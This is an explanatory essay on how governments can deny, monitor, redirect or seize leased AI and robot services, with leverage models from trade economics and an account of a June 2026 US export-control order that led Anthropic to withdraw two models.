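# Government control of leased AI systems and the risk of state or military capture of an automated economy

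## What is a leased AI system, and who can switch it off?

A leased AI system is an AI model, computing capacity or a robot that a customer uses for a fee while the supplier keeps technical control of it. A law firm that pays monthly for a chatbot leases one, and so does a start-up that rents chips in a data centre. The supplier can suspend, update or monitor the system even after the customer has built its work around it. Governments regulate these suppliers, buy from them and sometimes own part of them. A government with power over a supplier may therefore also have power over the supplier's customers, including those in other countries.

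A hypothetical warehouse rents forty robots. A shift manager enters an order to bring a pallet from bay 6 to loading dock 2. The warehouse's stock software sends the order over the internet to the robot company's fleet service, which checks that the warehouse's account is valid. The fleet service then sends a description of the job, with recent camera images, to a general-purpose AI model running in a cloud company's data centre. The model returns a plan that specifies which robot should go, which aisle it should take, and how it should get round a broken crate. The fleet service turns the plan into positions and speeds and sends them to the robot. Only the last step happens inside the building, where a small computer on the robot drives its wheels and applies the brakes when people are in the way.

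Many warehouse robots are simpler and plan their routes with ordinary software on a local server. They do not need the model, but they may still need to pass the account check.

| Layer | What it does for the warehouse | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Perform the calculations | Their owner, most often a cloud company |
| Data centre | Houses, powers and cools the chips | A cloud company or a property developer |
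| Cloud | Rents out the chips and decides whose jobs run | The cloud company |
| Model | Works out the plan | The developer that trained it, or a cloud company that hosts it |
| Robot software | Checks the account, steers the robot, installs updates | The robot company |

A failure at any one of these layers can leave the pallet in bay 6. The firms in the right-hand column also rent from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model developers, own very little of the computing power they use. *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

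The chain can be longer. In data from 2025, Epoch AI recorded a plan for a site in Abilene, Texas, under which Oracle would lease the cluster of chips and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Epoch noted that the plans were unsettled. If they went ahead and the robot company bought its model from OpenAI, there would be five contracts between the owner of the Texas site and the warehouse, and the warehouse would be a party to only one of them.

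Google, by contrast, designs chips, operates data centres, sells cloud services and trains its own models, so an order to this one company could reach four of the five layers. It holds around 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips Google designed.

A chip designer such as Nvidia has less power once it has sold a chip. It can refuse the next shipment, but the owner still controls the chips already in a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, discusses ways to build remote enforcement into the hardware, among other proposals. They judged these proposals to be at very different stages of readiness.

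Engineers in one country can administer a data centre in another, so its location doesn't settle who can switch off the AI systems running there. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes countries that no longer consider local data centres enough and insist on full operational control of the cloud. Some also want majority local ownership.

### What the supplier keeps after delivery

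An ordinary forklift will work for its buyer even if its maker objects or no longer exists. A warehouse that leases robots has the machines on site, but the supplier keeps most of what makes them useful.

The supplier can suspend the warehouse's account by marking the digital key it issued as invalid. Every request from the warehouse carries this key, and the supplier's server checks it before doing anything else. The same change works for an unpaid bill, a suspected hacker or a government order, and the supplier can apply it to one user, one model or a whole country. The supplier can also slow the service down without stopping it. If the service is cut off, the robots might finish the current job or stop in the aisle, depending on their design.

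The supplier can also replace the model or the robot's software overnight with an update, usually to fix something. But a new version can also refuse jobs that the old one accepted, or give another user's jobs priority, while the service looks normal to warehouse staff. Usage logs record who asked for what and when, which for a warehouse is nearly a full record of its trade.

A contract may restrict when the supplier can suspend service, but the restriction is a promise about a power that the supplier still has.

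Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that users with enough computing power can run such a model independently of its developer. The developer cannot revoke access to the model, and has no logs to read if the customer owns the machines. Sastry and colleagues likewise note that officials can restrict access to physical chips far more easily than to data, algorithms or trained models.

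Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, holds 80 gigabytes, so a customer would need 35 of them just to hold the model. Compression lowers the number, and a warehouse could probably manage with a much smaller model. If a customer runs Kimi K3 on rented chips, the model's developer can't switch it off, but the cloud company can. The customer also has no claim on the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future generations of its firms' models, which would leave users abroad with a working copy that slowly goes out of date.

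Buying the robots doesn't necessarily protect a warehouse from a shutdown. If it owns all forty robots but leases the cloud service that steers them, losing that service can still stop them.

### Four orders a state could give

*Denial* is an order to cut off someone's access. The US government came close to this in June 2026, when it required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. The company could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Denial takes little effort from the government because the supplier enforces it through its account check. It is also hard to hide, since the customer finds out at the next request.

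*Monitoring* is an order to hand over logs or watch a customer's use, and the customer may never find out. Woodward and Rogoyski connect these two orders to work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on global networks such as financial messaging. Farrell and Newman distinguished a "chokepoint effect", in which a state cuts an adversary off from a network, from a "panopticon effect", in which it reads the network's traffic. A chokepoint is a supplier or link that many users depend on and few can replace.

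Customers can partly protect themselves from monitoring with confidential computing, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes as a way to train or query a model on sensitive data without exposing the data even to the cloud provider. As of April 2026, at least two US cloud companies offered it in data centres across Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries, at a premium too high for some markets. It doesn't prevent a provider from cutting customers off, because the provider can still stop a job it can't read.

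*Redirection* makes the system serve someone other than its customer. The cloud company might reassign some of the warehouse's chips to an intelligence agency, which would slow the warehouse's service. Or the robot company might change the fleet's instructions so that army pallets leave first. Changing the instructions requires much more of the supplier than denial does, because its engineers have to write, test and maintain the change. They could also refuse or leak it.

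*Seizure* means taking possession of the robots, the data centre or the company. It may often be the least useful of the four orders, because possessing a leased machine doesn't give control of the service it depends on. Soldiers who take the forty robots can't use them unless the fleet service accepts their commands. If they take the data centre, they still need its staff, passwords and electricity.

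If the warehouse is in one country and its suppliers are in another, the local government can seize the robots but can't command the model. The suppliers' government can stop the robots even though it has no physical access to them, so the warehouse's operator has to keep both governments satisfied.

All of these capacities have legitimate uses. Sastry and colleagues proposed that policymakers use computing power to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules against reckless uses. Those aims correspond fairly closely to monitoring, redirection and denial. They also listed the centralisation of power among the risks of their proposals, and asked for substantive and procedural safeguards on every control.

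### Regulation, procurement and capture

A state deals with a supplier in several roles, and different checks apply to each. As a regulator, it issues rules and licences, which the supplier can usually challenge in court. As a customer, it decides what to buy and on what terms, subject to its budget and procurement law. As a shareholder, it votes and may appoint directors under company law. As a military commander, it gives orders to soldiers, but a general has no authority over a robot company's engineers unless a statute grants it.

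Problems tend to start when officials use their power in one role to get something they couldn't get in another, for example by hinting that a licence depends on the price of a military contract. You can't tell which roles a government plays from a supplier's nationality. Epoch AI counts chips sold to companies based in China as one category, but warns that the label does not mean government ownership.

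*Capture* is lasting control of economic activity by a state, an army or a faction within either, without the legal and political checks that should apply. The definition includes factions because a security service could use its access to a supplier against the elected government it works for. It excludes a company that exploits its own customers, however much harm it does, unless officials back it.

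Ordinary regulation is not capture either. If a safety inspector shuts down the warehouse's robots after one injures a worker, the owner can appeal and the robots can return to work. Even a foolish rule is not capture as long as a court can strike it down and officials obey the court.

Wartime procurement more closely resembles capture. A government at war may issue a priority order, which a supplier must by law fill before its other customers' orders, so the warehouse may wait weeks for service. But the army pays, a statute limits what it can demand, and the legislature can end the arrangement. Cases that change gradually are harder to classify. If a cabinet renews an emergency order every ninety days for ten years and ignores the judges who object, the arrangement becomes capture at some point, but nobody could say exactly when.

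### How concentrated is the supply?

The best figures are for chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated at about 2.3 times an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance varies with the job. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch's data of January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

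Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it omits some owners and chips smuggled into China. I would be surprised if better data changed the overall picture.

The country figures are older. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters within its borders and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. A 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still used the May 2025 figure for the American share, which suggests that no newer one was available. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90%, citing a CNAS index. That matches the sum of Epoch's figures, but it may not be an independent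 check.

Epoch's company figures count chips by owner, and its country figures count them by location. The chips in an American company's data centre in Ireland count towards both the company's total and Ireland's, and the American and Irish governments each have some power over them.

Many national projects to build "sovereign" AI still involve US companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) tracks more than 170 such projects. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so roughly half of all the projects have a disclosed US partner.

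Figures for rented robots are much weaker. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) that the worldwide fleet of robots rented as a service grew 31% in 2024, to more than 24,500. Suppliers sold more than 199,000 professional service robots that year. These figures don't give the share of robots that are rented, because the first is the number in service and the second is a single year's sales.

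The International Federation of Robotics reported shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots for 2025, 117,500 of them for transport and logistics. Worldwide, transport and logistics robots were still mainly sold outright, but renting was already dominant in the United States, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, while the federation knew of 944 producers a year earlier. It doesn't scale the sample up to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages comparisons between editions because the sample changes.

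Even a perfect count of rented robots would miss bought robots that need their maker's servers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation, far more than the known rental fleet. There is no good figure for how many robots of any kind would stop if their suppliers switched off the services they depend on.

Use of AI models is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the computing capacity behind OpenAI at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, but these totals include OpenAI's own research and training as well as its customers' requests. Business surveys ask firms whether they use AI, or AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A firm that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot would answer yes, and so would a warehouse that can't move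 goods without AI, so the answers don't show how much each firm depends on it.

Those two firms differ in fallback capacity, the share of its output that a customer can keep up when the leased system is off. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose a related measure for countries, the computing power a nation controls divided by all the computing power it uses. They compare a nation without such control to one that flies from borrowed aircraft carriers, which the lender can take away. This ratio would be less informative for a firm, because people and older machines can also do the work. A warehouse with forty rented robots, ten forklifts and enough trained drivers might keep half its pallets moving. If it then sold the forklifts and let the drivers go, it might move almost none, but an adoption survey would record the same answer before and after.

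## How does dependence on a leased system become leverage?

*Leverage* is the ability to obtain a concession by threatening a loss that the other side cannot easily avoid. A warehouse that has sold its forklifts depends on its robot supplier. This does the warehouse no harm while the robots keep running, but anyone who can stop them can threaten to do so unless the warehouse meets a demand. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory of leverage by studying trade and banking, and much of it applies to leased AI systems.

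Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, trace geoeconomics to the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) treated lopsided trade as a source of power. One of his cases was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the east. If a small country sells most of its exports to one large neighbour, a halt in trade would be disastrous for the small country but only a nuisance for the large one. The large country can then ask for political favours, perhaps without mentioning trade.

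This leverage can develop without anyone planning it. Hirschman pointed out that Germany had turned to these countries even before Hitler came to power, because both it and they were debtors with weak currencies. Likewise, a warehouse rents robots because they are cheap and useful, and the power this gives the supplier's government is a by-product. Hirschman advised small countries to keep any single great trading country from taking too large a share of their trade.

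Companies can gain a similar power over one another. Ten robot firms may compete for a warehouse's contract, so none can charge much more than the others. After signing, the warehouse widens its aisles to fit the chosen firm's robots, rewrites its stock software to use their commands, and trains its staff on them. Most of that work would be useless with another firm's robots, so at renewal the supplier can raise the fee by nearly as much as switching would cost the warehouse.

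Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) analysed it as a fight over quasi-rents, the amount an investment earns in its current use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. Oliver Williamson, who also developed the theory in the 1970s, stressed that a buyer with many possible suppliers before signing may have only one afterwards. Klein and colleagues discussed two main protections. One firm can buy the other, which removes the risk that a separate owner cancels the contract, or the two can write a contract that makes exploitation costly.

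Neither remedy works as well against a state. If the warehouse bought the robot company, it would not have to fear a greedy supplier, but the robot company's home government could still order it to stop the service, and a contract doesn't bind a government that never signed it. A government may also want something other than the money a supplier usually wants, such as customer records or a change in whom the warehouse trades with.

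### What would a cut-off cost?

A rough formula gives the amount that a customer stands to lose:

Loss = (1 − r) × V × T + S

Here r is the fraction of its normal output that the customer can still produce without the leased system. V is the customer's value added per day (its sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services), T is the number of days it needs to get a replacement working, and S is the one-off cost of switching. A threat works only if this loss, multiplied by the customer's estimate of the probability of a cut-off, exceeds the cost of complying.

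The figures in this example are invented. A large warehouse company adds $1 million of value a day using leased robots. It still has forklifts and trained drivers, so it could produce 70% of that value without the robots (r = 0.7), and it could bring in another firm's robots in 20 days for $2 million. A cut-off would cost it 0.3 × $1 million × 20 + $2 million, or $8 million. A few years later, the drivers have left, nobody remembers how to run the building on paper, and a replacement would take 90 days. With r at 0.1, a cut-off would cost 0.9 × $1 million × 90 + $2 million, or $83 million.

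Suppose a government demands something that would cost the company $5 million. The last column gives the lowest probability of a cut-off at which the company would expect to lose less money by complying than by refusing.

| Situation (invented figures) | r | T | Loss | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers still there, quick replacement | 0.7 | 20 days | $8 million | 63% |
| Drivers gone, quick replacement | 0.1 | 20 days | $20 million | 25% |
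| Drivers still there, slow replacement | 0.7 | 90 days | $29 million | 17% |
| Drivers gone, slow replacement | 0.1 | 90 days | $83 million | 6% |

Losing the drivers alone adds $12 million to the loss, and slower replacement alone adds $21 million. Together they add $75 million, because each extra day of waiting now costs $900,000 instead of $300,000. The last column, which shows how likely a threat must be before the company should take it seriously, may matter more than the loss itself. At the start, the company could ignore any threat it thought was probably a bluff. By the end, it would have to take seriously a 6% chance that the threat was real, so a vague hint from an official might be enough to sway it.

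The formula is crude. Tired staff may keep up 70% of output for a week but much less after a month, and some orders are delayed rather than lost. The formula also ignores the possibility that the company fails. At $900,000 a day, $30 million in reserves would run out on day 34, so a replacement that arrives on day 90 would come too late. For a hospital, the worst losses would be harm to patients, which value added doesn't measure.

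The time a customer needs to replace a leased system depends partly on its own choices, such as how closely it has tied its software to one supplier, and partly on how many others are looking for a replacement. If one warehouse loses its robots, an installation crew can start the next morning and finish in 20 days. If 1,000 warehouses lose theirs on the same day and there are 250 crews, the crews need four rounds, and the last warehouses wait 80 days.

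Computing power could be even harder to replace quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and their memory chips that already exist, before any mass cut-off. A customer that has lost American services and doesn't trust Chinese ones would have to compete for the roughly one-tenth of computing power outside those two countries' control, much of which is presumably in use. Its new supplier might also rent chips from the same cloud company as the old one. A firm that tests its emergency plan alone, under normal conditions, could therefore badly underestimate T.

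### Why the last alternatives matter most

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger set out a formal model of these threats. A dominant state, which they call a hegemon, makes a foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can comply and keep its access, or refuse and lose every input that the hegemon controls. It complies if

profit with access − cost of complying ≥ profit without access.

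The hegemon's power over a firm is the gap between the firm's profit with the hegemon's service and its profit with the best alternative, because the firm would leave rather than give up more than that. A government can widen the gap by making the alternatives worse or its own country's service better. A robot supplier whose machines improve every year therefore adds to its government's leverage, even if nobody at the company or in the government intends this. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), a response to related work by the same economists, likewise treats economic coercion as a bargaining problem in which power depends on what each side could do without a deal.

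The model by Clayton and colleagues covers a later period than the warehouse formula. They let the firm rearrange all its purchases after a cut-off, which leaves out the first chaotic weeks. But they assume that a country can't build a whole new industry in that time, so any serious alternative has to exist before the threat.

They find that power grows very steeply as alternatives disappear. Suppose that a customer buys some input from several foreign suppliers and the hegemon withdraws the ones it controls. The effective price of the input, which allows for having to make do with poorer substitutes, rises by a factor of

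(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

The share of the customer's foreign spending on the input that goes to suppliers under the hegemon's control is ω (omega). The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily buyers can swap one country's version for another's, and a low value means that swapping is hard. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and most services and 1.78 for financial services. With those values the formula gives:

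| Share under the hegemon's control | Price rise, goods and most services | Price rise, financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 1.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | about 370 times |

For financial services, reducing the share of supply outside the hegemon's control from 10% to 1% multiplies the price by 19 again. The damage to the firm as a whole is much smaller than these factors, because the firm may spend little on the input and may have a domestic substitute. Estimates of σ for finance are also noisy, and when σ is this close to 1, a small error changes the result greatly.

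Clayton and colleagues applied the full model to 2019 trade data. The United States and its allies often supplied more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that a country bought, and finance was a major source of their power. Nearly all of China's power came from manufacturing. These figures estimate what a cut-off would cost the target. They don't show that any government made a threat or that anyone gave in to one.

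The steepness is also a reason for hope. Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative provider with only 10% of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion. Applied to AI, this would mean that access to a modest supplier outside American control could keep a country fairly safe from the American cloud companies, even if it couldn't match them.

But this result assumes a small target and constant prices, so that the alternative provider can always serve one more customer at the old price. That assumption would fail if a government cut off half the world at once, because everyone affected would turn to the same 10% and most would be stuck in the queue described above. A small alternative therefore protects a country well when a hegemon singles it out, but much less in a general shutdown.

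Whether a customer has an alternative depends on who is making the threat. A warehouse that can switch from one American model to another can avoid a price rise by one company, but not an order from the US government that covers both. A government can also threaten more than one kind of service. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that much of a hegemon's power comes from *joint threats*, in which a target that refuses one demand loses several relationships at once. A government could threaten a customer's AI model, its chips and its access to dollar payments together. The customer might have a tolerable substitute for any one of them but not be able to replace all three.

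It is an open question whether leased AI is closer to goods or to finance in these terms. A bank needs the payment system that other banks use, but a warehouse can use a different AI model from its neighbour's with little inconvenience, so AI should be easier to replace. However, few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and a customer that has built its routines around one model may find that another does the job differently.

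### Denial, monitoring and redirection

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explained that activity concentrates in a few hubs because a newcomer to a network usually gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. Each newcomer then makes that hub more attractive to the next. A rival must offer a better service and also persuade many users to switch at the same time. Farrell and Newman exempted ordinary markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, which would probably include markets for simple robots that run without a remote service.

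Farrell and Newman argued that a state can exploit a network hub only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that control. They compared SWIFT and the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. The United States could monitor its traffic and shut banks out of it, but only when its European allies agreed. With the internet, the United States could get information from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off. Farrell and Newman presented the two cases as a "plausibility probe", so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The American order of June 2026 suggests that the government does have a legal means of denying access to AI models.

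*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. Denial of service fits this definition well. The customer has to know about the threat, and the formula above measures how much it would lose. But the threat gives the government the most leverage before it is carried out. Once the robots have stopped, the company starts to replace them, so restoring service is worth less to it each day. In the invented example with a 90-day wait, restoring service on day 60 would save the company only the last 30 days of losses, or $27 million, plus any switching costs it hadn't yet paid.

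Monitoring can make later threats more effective, even though it doesn't require the customer to concede anything. A government that reads the fleet's logs can estimate r and T for each customer and identify those that have sold their forklifts and would give in to a small threat. But a cut-off ends the flow of logs, so an intelligence agency might oppose a denial order that the trade ministry wants.

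Redirection lets a government use a leased system without the customer's consent. If the robot company quietly moves army pallets first, the warehouse is never asked to comply, so the burden of complying is irrelevant. The government's gain depends on how much capacity it can divert before the staff notice or an engineer talks. A customer that finds out has a strong reason to leave, as does every other customer who hears about it.

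### What limits a threat?

The most direct challenge to Hirschman came from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), he used bargaining theory to argue that one side's greater dependence doesn't in itself give the other side political influence. Suppose the robot company already charges the highest fee the warehouse will pay. If the government adds a political demand, the warehouse is better off leaving unless the fee falls to compensate. The government is in effect buying the concession, which it will do only if it values the concession more than the lost money. Wagner concluded that a large state which already uses tariffs to get the best possible terms of trade has no influence left over for politics.

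In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman gave several reasons to think that trade confers less influence than his own book had implied.

Wagner's point is a good one and fits the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which fees and political concessions both use up the customer's gain from staying rather than leaving. But it seems weaker for leased AI systems. A contract often fixes the fee before the customer becomes dependent, which leaves a large gain for someone to exploit later. The fee also goes to the supplier, while the concession goes to the government, which may be quite willing to sacrifice a company's revenue for a political aim. The company then has a reason to resist, and may help the customer more than any clause in the contract would.

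Carrying out a threat also hurts the government, because the supplier loses sales and pays less tax, and other customers start to doubt their own contracts. The prospect of these losses can protect a large customer or a group of customers who act together, but it does little for a single small firm. Clayton and colleagues note that a hegemon can exclude one tiny firm without changing the wider market, so the punishment does the hegemon no harm. A threat that works does even less harm to the government, since nobody has to switch anything off. The losses also fail to deter people who don't bear them. A security service isn't funded by a robot company's taxes, and a ruler whose revenue comes from automated production may worry less about the goodwill of workers.

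A government has less leverage if it doesn't keep its promises, because a customer that expects another demand next month may refuse this one. The probability in the formula should therefore be the amount by which complying reduces the risk of a cut-off. If refusing brings a 25% risk and complying still leaves a 15% risk, complying lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. For the company facing an $83 million loss, that reduction is worth $8.3 million, compared with nearly $21 million if complying removed the risk entirely.

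A government can make a series of small demands, each of which may cost less to meet than to resist, even if together they cost more. A sensible response would be to give in once and start switching suppliers. In the invented example, a planned switch costs only $2 million because the old robots keep working until the new ones are ready, which avoids the $81 million cost of an interruption. But this requires a supplier that the same government has no power over. It also requires some secrecy, because a government that monitors the fleet might see the work shifting to other machines and act before the switch was complete.

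Repeated coercion gives everyone a reason to leave, including those who haven't yet received a demand. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, countries that expect a hegemon to take all the gains from its service ban the service and rely on their own. They all end up worse off than they would be without the threat of coercion. The hegemon loses too, and it can gain power by binding itself in advance to take less, for example through an international organisation. This result is stylised, and Clayton and colleagues don't expect a complete break in practice, but the general pattern has precedents. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Europe later built the Galileo satellites partly to avoid depending on American GPS.

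Leaving takes years, however, and an official who will be out of office by then may not care. A hegemon can also slow customers' exit by keeping its prices low, so that rivals abroad never grow large enough to compete. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China could gain power this way by subsidising its manufactured exports. AI models or robots could likewise be sold at prices that customers would welcome and no new supplier could match.

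An alternative built to avoid dependence can also become a chokepoint. In the 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a system for sending payment messages and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and American rivals worried about depending on a competitor's system, so a group of them built SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. Farrell and Newman chose SWIFT as their main example of a network that governments can use to watch banks and cut them off.

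## What happened when the US government had two AI models withdrawn?

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US Commerce Department order restricted foreign access to them. Both models were available again within three weeks. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

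Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Within days, US officials became concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks.

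On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had to apply for a licence before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes this requirement. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

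The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says it shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic is an interested party, but the explanation is believable. An online service can usually estimate a customer's location from their internet connection, but a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago would pass a location check and still be a foreign national.

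Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect people's citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could use that information to apply a similar order only to foreigners. American customers would then keep their service, and the government would hear fewer complaints at home.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risks, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.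 Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The two sides disagree about how the order came about. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. According to an article by Elly Rostoum for the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and no real request to cooperate. Neither side has published a record of these conversations.

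Anthropic also says it tested older and rival models and found that they could do what had alarmed the government, but it ran those tests itself during a dispute about its own product. The finding has some outside support. According to a *New York Times* report cited in law professor Théodore Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Anthropic is the only source for its claim that government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

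### How one letter could stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that exports an item without a required licence breaks the law.

An export in this sense can happen entirely within the United States. If an American engineer in a Texas office gives controlled technology to a colleague from India, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Through this rule, a law about foreign trade also covers foreigners living in the United States.

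The bureau usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says they often come before broader public restrictions. It found nothing new in the use of a letter but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Earlier letters about chips covered dealings with specific parties, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

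The government doesn't normally publish these letters. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Lawyers who wrote earlier, including Rozenshtein on 15 June, had to infer the letter's legal basis from press reports and Anthropic's description.

The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports about the models gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those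 services. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of their country or intended use of the model.

Two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked what evidence he had used, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

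At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, the bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. As reported, his answer covered how the bureau sends letters, but not whether the act's separate process for emerging technologies should have applied.

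### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, she sends text to a data centre and gets text back. The model stays on the supplier's machines. Rozenshtein considered three things the government might be treating as the export: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its answers, and access to the running system.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of those employees to fix the problem that worried the government.

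The government has a more promising case for controlling the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If software for attacking computers is such an item, an answer that helps someone write it might count as technology. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models as a whole. Harvard Law Review objected that it didn't mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to produce.

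That leaves access, where the government's own past statements weaken its case. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown's lawyers wrote about the order. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both took the bill as a sign that existing law probably doesn't cover such access.

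Harvard Law Review added that, for foreigners inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that access allows *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this, which helps the government's case.

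But the regulations already cover a similar case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. A skilled person can sometimes work back from the object code to the source. Even so, giving a foreigner object code in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export. The essay argued that there was no good reason to treat the possibility of distilling a model more strictly. It added that an exception for widely disseminated software might have covered Fable 5.

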